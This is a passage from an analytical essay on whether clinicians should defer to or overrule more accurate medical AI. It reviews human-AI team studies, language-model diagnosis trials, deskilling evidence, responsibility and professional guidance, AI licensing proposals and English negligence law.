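| Humans alone, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 |
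| AI alone, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but the combination beat the AI alone only where people were already more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

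If this explanation is correct, it is a problem for the total evidence view. Clinicians who are less accurate than an AI have the most reason to follow it, but they would also be the worst at choosing when to overrule it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to the results. That counts against some of the hopes for AI that displays its uncertainty, though a warning that a particular fact is missing might work better than a confidence score.

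The medical review that the essay cites, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat more encouraging. It analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely perform as well as their different strengths would allow. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the average gain over clinicians alone was seven percentage points, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI. Some did, so it is possible for clinicians to choose well when to overrule the AI.

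### Which verdicts clinicians overrule

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show how to check whether clinicians are choosing well. They prove that the more-than-half rule holds whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician and the clinician sticks with any diagnosis the two agree on. They then examine seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final verdict.

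Their counts can also be used to calculate how often clinicians would have been right if they had chosen at random which AI verdicts to overrule. This rate, given in the second-last column, is the share of all disagreements in which the clinician's first verdict was correct.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right when overruling |
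|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

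In each of the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their corrections made the final verdicts less accurate than the AI's. Emanuel and his co-authors would predict this result. The clinicians were better than chance at choosing which of the AI's verdicts to overrule, but not by enough to keep their corrections from lowering accuracy. The radiologists who read knee scans did hardly better than if they had chosen at random.

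Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different problem, because clinicians were, if anything, overruling the better systems more often than the worse ones. Clinicians kept their own verdict in 68% to 87% of disagreements in the four studies where the AI was better, and in 47% to 73% in the other three.

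The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies stand out because clinicians chose their exceptions very well. They were also the only two studies that used a real AI instead of a simulated one. A real system may tend to fail in ways that an experienced doctor can recognise, for example when an image is blurred, while a simulated system may fail on cases that give no such warning. The simulations would then understate how well clinicians can correct a real AI. But neither real system was more accurate than the clinicians, and there were only 97 disagreements about spinal X-rays, so the seven studies can't show how well doctors would correct a real AI that is more accurate than they are.

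### Doctors working with language models

The result most often used to argue against letting clinicians correct AI comes from a trial led by Stanford researchers, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, as well as their usual reference sources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers ran it alone.

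The physicians with GPT-4 might not have done much better by copying its answers, despite its score of 92%, because they had to write their own questions to it and may never have received the answers that earned that score. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians asked poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. Only dismissing a correct suggestion counts as overruling the AI, and the trial did not measure how often this happened.

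The same group's next trial moved from diagnosis to decisions about care, such as whether to biopsy a lung mass now or wait for more scans. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. They also did as well as GPT-4 alone, so any harm from letting doctors reject its advice was too small for the trial to detect.

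A third trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether organising the exchange between doctor and AI would help. Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed. Cohen gives the average scores of the 70 physicians in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
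| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their opinion before the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone did not score significantly higher than the physicians who used it. Among physicians who gave their opinion first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. So most changes of mind that affected the score were improvements, but about one in five made the answer worse.

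The AI was less independent than the doctors may have realised. Although the researchers had told it to reason independently, in a sample of 58 cases it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the AI agrees with a doctor who went first, it may therefore be repeating the doctor's opinion rather than independently confirming it.

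These trials do not establish that doctors improve on a language model, and later evidence hasn't settled the question. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the uncertainty was wide enough that they could have been much better or much worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies and could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The Stanford-led trials all used GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, so doctors would have to be better at choosing when to overrule them to improve on their results.

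### Using the doctor's verdict without letting the doctor decide

Doctors may know things that an AI doesn't and still be bad at deciding when to overrule it. Researchers can test for that knowledge separately by combining the two verdicts with a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with more than 2,100 written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses from doctors and five language models. Groups of models outperformed 85% of the individual doctors, but groups that also included doctors were the most accurate, because when the models failed, a human often knew the answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another.

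Each doctor in this study gave an opinion, and a computer combined the opinions afterwards, so no doctor overruled an AI. The result supports part of the total evidence view, that a doctor's judgement can be useful evidence even when the AI is more accurate, but it doesn't support the common assumption that the doctor should weigh that evidence. A hospital applying this result might ask the doctor for a diagnosis without showing them the AI's, then act on an estimate that combines the two.

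Doctors might find such a system hard to accept, and it would be difficult to reconcile with the World Medical Association's rule that a physician must have final authority. It would also have to be tested again in each place it was used. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a claim about people catching an AI's errors applies only to a particular task, mix of cases, model version and way of working.

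### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for letting clinicians and AI work together comes from medical imaging. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers better image interpretation AI's most important contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomised trials support it.

The largest trial of AI in breast screening involved about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests, so they could disregard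 the AI.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The percentage of cancers detected can rise without benefiting patients if screening finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. A better sign of benefit is a fall in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Women at least did not seem to do worse when AI took over part of the work.

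The trial is good evidence that patients benefit when radiologists use AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether they benefit when radiologists can overrule it, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists may have made the AI safe to use by dismissing many false alarms. They may also have dismissed some cancers that the AI had marked, and the percentage detected might have been higher without the radiologists. The researchers could investigate this by following up the women whom the AI rated as high-risk but the radiologists did not recall.

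### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Clinicians may reject correct AI advice, which is the concern raised in the JAMA essay, or accept wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of the subject find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts. But both tendencies can occur in the same profession, and even in the same experiment.

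In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, twelve radiologists diagnosed lesions on knee MRI scans, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis. In the 284 cases where the AI was right and the radiologist was initially wrong, the radiologist kept the wrong diagnosis 238 times (84%). Radiologists switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in only 21 of the 223 cases (9%) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

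Campagner and colleagues attribute the first kind of error to "self-anchoring", meaning that a person may be reluctant to abandon an opinion they have already given. The radiologists might have been just as stubborn with a human colleague. If so, telling them how accurate the AI is would not help much, and it might be better to show them its conclusion before they give their own.

In the study of colorectal lesions, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected correct advice. Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, judged 504 video clips with a real AI. In 1,494 cases, the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The endoscopist switched to the AI's wrong verdict in 540 of these (36%). Endoscopists rejected correct advice in 251 of 1,078 cases (23%). Even so, the endoscopists and the AI did better together than either did alone, because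 the endoscopists accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice.

A strict duty to follow the AI would stop clinicians from rejecting its correct advice (algorithm aversion), but it would also force them to accept its wrong advice (automation bias). The radiologists would have corrected all 284 of their mistakes and lost all 223 of their correct verdicts, a small improvement. The endoscopists would have corrected 1,078 mistakes and lost 1,494 correct verdicts. Which error a hospital should worry about more depends on which its clinicians make. A general warning not to trust AI too much could easily make the radiologists worse.

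Clinicians might learn to avoid both errors if they found out when they had made them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and argues that their pessimistic conclusion reflects experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. People can't learn where an AI fails if they are new to it and never hear which answers were correct. Many clinicians are in a similar position. A radiologist who dismisses a flag may never hear what happened to the patient, although the hospital could tell them. Such feedback might not make clinicians better than a very accurate AI, but experiments in which people had no chance to learn can't show whether it would.

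### Whether clinicians will still be able to check

Even if clinicians can pick out the AI's mistakes today, they may lose the ability by relying on it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that spots polyps. They then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

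The 19 endoscopists were all experienced. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have been responsible. Researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the AI's help, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived. Either the endoscopists had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

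Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's prompt and looked less carefully without it. The effect on patients would be the same, but a lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study did not follow the endoscopists for long enough to see whether they recovered.

If deskilling does occur, it could make a second doctor's review harmful. In the worked example, the AI alone got 900 of 1,000 patients right. A hospital that let a second doctor settle disagreements got 928 right, if that doctor was right in 80% of the disputed cases. If years of relying on AI reduced that 80% to 65%, the total would fall to 889, and the hospital would do better to follow the AI alone, only because its doctors had become less skilled and not because the AI had become more accurate.

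The JAMA essay treats deskilling as a reason to expect AI alone to pull further ahead. Deskilling is also a reason for hospitals to make clinicians practise, as long as their corrections are still worth having. Clinicians could make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although in Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first scored about 9% lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first. They could also work without AI on some days, as clinicians at the Polish centres did, but then some patients get a less thorough examination for the sake of future ones. Practising on old scans with known answers would put no patient at risk, and would show the hospital whether its clinicians could still find the kinds of error that the AI makes.

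Where clinicians' corrections already do more harm than good, there is less reason to preserve the skill for everyday checking. A hospital can still find many of the AI's errors from tissue samples and later scans, even if nobody could have spotted them at the time. But Emanuel himself expects hospitals to need doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, and those doctors will have to stay in practice even if they hardly ever overrule it.

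## Who answers for a verdict the clinician did not reach

Suppose the physician with the head scan sees no bleed but follows the detector, which has wrongly flagged one. After needless treatment, the patient might ask why the physician thought there was a bleed and whose fault the mistake was. The physician can't say what in the image set off the flag. It also seems harsh to blame the physician for a mistake they would not have made alone.

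Some critics of deference use cases like this to argue that either clinicians have no duty to follow opaque systems, or they can't be solely responsible for the result. Their reason is that a clinician's professional duties include explaining a diagnosis and taking the blame if it was careless, and a clinician who defers to an opaque system can't fully do either. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, borrow the term "responsibility choreography" for an arrangement in which clinicians keep all the accountability but have lost the power to decide. The objection applies only to the professional duty, because who answers for the diagnosis doesn't change the chance that the patient has a bleed.

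### The responsibility gap

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* sets out two conditions that philosophers usually require before holding someone responsible for an outcome. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing, and must have had enough power over the outcome. A doctor who passes on an AI's cancer diagnosis without knowing how the system reached it, or how anyone could have prevented a mistake, may meet neither condition. If nobody else meets them either, there is a "responsibility gap", in which someone has been wronged but no person is responsible.

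Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) point out in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that blame is only part of the problem, because doctors who lose control over a system may also be unable to justify their decisions to patients or meet their own professional standards.

Doctors have long relied on results they can't explain. Suppose a laboratory reports that a patient's blood potassium is dangerously high, and the doctor gives a drug to lower it. The patient's potassium was normal, but red blood cells had burst in the sample tube and released potassium. The doctor is to blame only if they ignored a warning, such as a note that the sample was damaged. Otherwise the laboratory has to explain what happened.

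Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that shared responsibility is normal in medicine but think opacity makes AI different. Members of a hospital team can in principle explain their contributions and question each other's, but when the team uses an opaque system, nobody can reconstruct a step the decision depended on.

An AI detector's error differs from a radiologist's, but a hospital can investigate both in similar ways. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed often can't explain why, beyond not having seen it, but the hospital can still ask whether the radiologist was rushed or the image was poor. If a detector misses a bleed, the hospital can ask whether anyone had tested it on this type of scanner, whether the supplier had changed the software, and whether somebody knew that it missed small bleeds. Either inquiry may or may not find that someone was careless.

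If nobody was careless, nobody deserves blame for a missed diagnosis, with or without AI. A test that finds 96% of bleeds will miss four in 100 even if everyone does their job perfectly. Those four patients still deserve an explanation, treatment for any harm, and perhaps compensation, and a hospital can decide in advance who will provide them. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that no hospital should be allowed to use an AI system until it has named the people or organisations responsible for testing it locally, monitoring it, training its users, reviewing incidents and switching it off. Patients would then know whom to ask about a missed bleed, although naming those responsible would not explain why the detector missed it.

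### Answering for the choice to rely

Defenders of the duty can reply that a clinician may answer for relying on the detector without answering for its output. The physician can't explain why the detector flagged the scan, but they can explain why they believed it. They could say, for instance, that it had been right in most earlier disagreements at this hospital, that this patient resembled the patients in those cases, and that they knew of no relevant fact that the detector lacked.

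People disagree about whether an AI system's accuracy is enough to justify acting on its output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments from both sides. One is that a physician needs only enough justification to act or not to act, and that accuracy provides it. Another is that clinicians must be able to justify their own reasoning, which seems to require an explanation of the AI's output. But a good track record is itself a justification for believing the output. An explanation would add most when the clinician suspects that the system has missed something about the patient.

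In the worked example, a doctor who always followed the AI would misdiagnose 100 patients, including 80 whom the doctor alone would have diagnosed correctly. Any of those 80 could fairly complain. The doctor could answer that the AI was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, and that nothing indicated that this patient was an exception. If the doctor had ignored the AI, 180 other patients would have had a similar complaint. The doctor could have explained to each of them the exact reasoning behind the wrong diagnosis, but that would probably have been little comfort.

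This reply assumes that the clinician knows the detector's record. Usually the hospital chose the system and holds any test results, so a clinician who has never seen them can answer only for trusting the hospital.

It also assumes that the clinician had a real chance to think. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a study in which expert pathologists under time pressure sometimes abandoned their own correct assessments for an AI's wrong ones. A department that allows 30 seconds for each scan shares responsibility for the AI findings its radiologists accept. Clinicians may also rely on a system without consciously choosing to. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, uses the term "soft delegation" for cases where an AI steers clinicians' attention and narrows the options they consider while they formally remain in charge.

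A clinician can have a duty to follow an AI and still be accountable for how they carry it out. Doctors have a duty to give antibiotics to a patient with bacterial sepsis, and they still answer for whether they did so promptly and checked for allergies. Similarly, a clinician with a prima facie duty to follow an AI must look for reasons to depart from it, and answers for how carefully they do so. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that a clinician who cannot decline an AI's recommendation can't sensibly be accountable for its consequences. That is a good argument against software that doesn't let doctors say no, but a clinician with a prima facie duty can still decline when there is good reason to.

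Responsibility should therefore be shared, rather than fall on the clinician alone. The clinician answers for how they relied on the system, the hospital for choosing and testing it, and the developer for how it was built.

### Meaningful human control

A person who is present and has a button to reject the AI's output may still have very little control over what happens. Philosophers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard meant to keep people responsible for what AI systems do.

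Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use a version of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018 from a theory of how people control their own actions. The first of its two conditions, "tracking", requires the AI and the organisation around it to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. For example, if a hospital's doctors find that false alarms do more harm than they had thought, somebody must be able to raise the detector's threshold. The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can really do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

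That person could be the radiologist who tested the detector on the hospital's own scans, rather than the physician at the bedside. A hospital could therefore meet both conditions even if its clinicians nearly always followed the AI.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that a system can't respond to reasons that nobody listens to. They discuss an AI that helps clinicians manage pain, and argue that patients and clinicians suffer an injustice when the system and the rules around it take too little account of what they know. A patient might say that their score is wrong, and find that staff believe the score instead. Software that displays its uncertainty won't help this patient if the hospital gives staff no time to listen or no authority to act on what they hear.

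Omeljančiuk and colleagues want the clinician to have control during the consultation itself and propose five requirements. The table applies them to the head scan.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the physician |
|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | The flag does not settle the diagnosis, and the physician may set it aside |
| No forced automation | Rejecting the flag is as easy as accepting it |
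| Traceability and explainability | The physician knows the detector's tested accuracy, its known failings and what kinds of patients it was trained on |
| Transparency towards patients | The physician tells the patient that AI contributed to the reading, and how much |
| Clinical authority over tools | The physician chooses which of the hospital's available tools to use for this patient |

A physician needs to know the detector's accuracy and failings to answer for relying on it. The priority given to clinical judgement is harder to defend. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that refusing without justification to use a tool known to reduce errors is a professional failure. But they think clinicians have a duty only to consult the tool, not to defer to it, and may set its recommendation aside whenever it conflicts with their own professional assessment.

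In diagnosis, this freedom covers every disagreement with the AI. A doctor who used it each time would do no better than without the AI, and so would have little reason to consult it.

Their argument works better for treatment. They follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who divided clinical judgement into the questions of what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done about it, and what should be done for this patient. They argue that answering the last question takes practical wisdom and a grasp of the patient's values, and that AI lacks both. Like Holm's argument about Hannah, this is a reason to leave the choice of treatment to the clinician and the patient, but a weak reason to let the clinician's reading of a scan override a better one.

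The ban on forced automation is also complicated. Omeljančiuk and colleagues criticise software that moves to the next case when a radiologist accepts a finding but demands a justification when they reject it. Such software does nothing about errors that the clinician and the AI share. Their paper cites an estimate that clinicians wrongly take an AI's agreement as confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. But if the AI is right in 69% of disagreements, asking clinicians to write a sentence before rejecting its verdict may well help patients.

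### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

The most specific guidance on disagreements between physicians and AI comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. Under this guidance, physicians who follow an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If they depart from it, they should document their reason, which should generally be that following it would not have upheld the standard of care.

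The rule about departures looks similar to a prima facie duty to follow the AI, because simply disagreeing with it does not seem to be enough reason to depart from it. But the rule applies to any AI the physician has chosen to use, however inaccurate, so it can't rest on Bjerring and Busch's argument. It may also be too strict. Dr Parker's plan to monitor the clot and PE-TER's full dose of blood thinners might both meet the standard of care. She would then lack the kind of reason the FSMB generally expects, although her patient's fear of the drugs seems a good reason to depart.

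For opaque systems, the FSMB expects physicians to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI arrived at its output. With a bleed detector, such an interpretation would be guesswork, and a plausible guess could mislead the patient. Asking the physician for the detector's record on similar patients would be better. The FSMB does say that hospitals and others who select AI tools should give physicians reports on how the tools perform.

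The FSMB makes the physician responsible partly because state boards regulate physicians and not tools. A board that wants somebody to answer for an AI's mistake has nobody else to discipline. This explains the rule but does not show that the physician was best able to prevent the mistake.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. In June 2026, the AMA committed to helping set standards for validating and explaining AI that supports clinical decisions. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA will also press for laws requiring clinical AI to work as part of a physician-led team.

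In August came AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgement
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession

According to Axios, the AMA released its framework with the Digital Medicine Society. As part of clinical judgement, the AMA expects physicians to integrate the evidence, balance risks and provide the accountability "that technology alone cannot". It also expects them to intervene when technology fails an individual patient, but the framework does not say how they should recognise such a failure when the AI is usually right and the physician usually wrong. The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and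 AI era* acknowledges that most people accept oversight as the physician's job but disagree about what it involves.

The AMA's October 2026 framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks themselves. Under the framework, as Kallur summarises it in the National Law Review, a provider should ask what the AI does, what evidence shows that it can do it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework's central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" and kept through continued good performance. Under the framework, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

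Under this rule, a physician who can't inspect or adjust a detector should be less responsible for its errors than the hospital and the developer. That fits the idea that physicians answer only for their choice to rely on the AI. But the framework isn't binding, and "authority" here means permission to perform a task, so an AI could earn the authority to diagnose without any physician having to believe its diagnoses. In November the AMA also decided to seek legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, so it does not want the law to enforce a duty to follow.

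The American College of Physicians advises physicians not to defer "entirely" to an AI, which would still allow them to adopt the AI's diagnosis in most cases, as long as they had thought about each case. The World Medical Association gives physicians the final say but does not tell them how to exercise it.

European law spreads responsibility more widely. Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, developers are mainly responsible for the safety of high-risk systems. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Omeljančiuk and colleagues complain that this leaves clinicians accountable for overseeing a system that neither they nor, often, the hospital can verify. They also point out that although the Act lets clinicians overrule the AI, a hospital can still penalise them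 for doing so, for instance because extra tests cost money.

None of these bodies recognises a duty to follow an AI because it is more accurate. This is only weak evidence that no such duty exists, because their rules have to cover poor systems as well as good ones, and physicians' associations have an interest in physicians' authority. The bodies also regard the division of responsibility as unsettled. On 12 November 2026 the AMA and the FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists the forum's priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce.

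### Licensing the AI instead

One solution is to stop asking clinicians to answer for verdicts they did not reach. In April 2026 JAMA published a proposal to license autonomous AI much as states license doctors. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who disagree about how much doctors add to AI, wrote it with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania. According to *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026), they define such AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

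Bergman explains the scheme in an interview, Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic as a newly qualified doctor does, with clinicians supervising it and reviewing its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for that setting and for particular tasks. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two. The AI would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

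Under one proposal, a new federal office would license AI, and the institution using it would carry "real responsibility" for testing and monitoring it. An earlier proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues is more specific about liability. According to the summary in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for AI that had a restricted licence or performed a high-risk task, and developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. The proposal is meant to replace or supplement clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call it a "clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*.

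Other papers reach similar conclusions without licensing. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* would keep the physician primarily liable while AI only advises. Once the AI acts alone, the hospital or company using it would be liable even if nobody was careless, with compulsory insurance to cover the cost. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* would make liability depend on how much the AI does without meaningful human review, and merely formal review would not count. This distinction is useful because without it a company could pay a doctor to approve hundreds of outputs an hour, call its AI supervised, and leave the doctor to take the blame.

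Physicians' organisations are divided over licensing AI, or at least cautious. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March calls for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The FSMB has not ruled them out. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. By contrast, Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, provides for licensed autonomous AI and says regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

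The question of a duty to follow does not arise when a licensed AI works alone, but it does when the AI hands a case to a physician with its own diagnosis. The licence would not settle what the physician should believe, because an AI that matches the median exam candidate may still be less accurate than the physician. Doctors are not bound by a licensed colleague's diagnosis either.

The same problem arises during the supervised period. Suppose the AI and the reviewing doctor are as accurate as in the worked example, and the clinic counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake. The AI would appear to be right about 740 patients in 1,000 when it was right about 900, and it might fail to get its licence because its reviewer was less accurate. To avoid this, the clinic would have to find out what was actually wrong with the 260 patients in dispute.

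## What negligence law asks of clinicians who follow or reject AI

By the time a negligence claim reaches court, everybody usually knows whether the AI was right. Suppose the detector flagged a bleed, the physician dismissed the flag, and the patient died of the bleed. The physician was wrong but not necessarily negligent. The patient's family must show that dismissing the flag fell below the standard of care and that this caused the death. In England, they must show that each is more likely than not. If prompt treatment would have given the patient only a 40% chance of survival, the claim would normally fail even if the physician had been careless.

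### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts judge doctors mainly by two cases that long predate medical AI. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electro-convulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The doctors had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Medical opinion was then divided about these precautions, and the patient lost. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

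In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a limit by holding that judges may reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis. Experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend. In that case, a child had died after doctors did not put a tube into his airway, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. The court found the opinion against using the tube defensible, so the family's claim also failed.

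As Berz notes, courts have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology. *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) resembles the head-scan case. A man was still unwell eight days after a head injury, and his general practitioner left him at home instead of sending him back to hospital. The man had a bleed that left him disabled. An expert defended the decision, saying the risk of a bleed was very small. The judge still found the general practitioner negligent, because the possible harm was so grave and a referral so easy, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

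A physician can therefore be right to believe there is no bleed and still be negligent for doing nothing more. Suppose an AI flags a bleed on a scan the physician has read as normal, such flags are correct only 5% of the time, and a colleague could reread the scan in ten minutes. Rereading 100 such scans would take about 17 hours and could find up to five bleeds. Most patients would probably think the rereading worthwhile, and a judge might too.

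*Bolam* also often permits more than one course of action. If some responsible radiologists would act on the flag and others would dismiss it after a careful second look, neither choice is negligent. The epistemic duty is stricter, because the physician's evidence usually makes one of the two conclusions more probable.

### Why Berz thinks accuracy alone creates no duty

A physician could try to defend dismissing every flag from the detector by finding experts who do the same. *Bolitho* makes this defense risky if the hospital's own figures show that the detector is usually right when it disagrees with the physician. But Berz argues that a court still could not infer a duty to follow the detector from its being statistically more accurate.

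Berz argues that courts are reluctant to treat statistics about a population as proof about one person. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women claimed that oral contraceptives had caused cardiovascular injuries. The court considered whether showing that the pills had doubled the risk would be enough to prove causation. A pill that more than doubles the risk of an injury accounts for more than half of the injuries among its users, so it probably caused any particular one. Berz stresses that even this reasoning needs sound and complete data, which clinicians rarely have about an AI.

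The comparison works better for causation than for the standard of care. A court examining one woman's injury may hope for evidence about what happened in her body, but a physician deciding how to respond to a scan has to act on probabilities. Doctors prescribe drugs based on average results in trials, and few people would call that improper.

Berz also requires a claimant to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, since an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform every doctor. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the objective standard Berz describes, under which courts compare a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession, so being worse than average is no defence. A doctor's own skill should therefore matter mainly when they are better than average and can show it.

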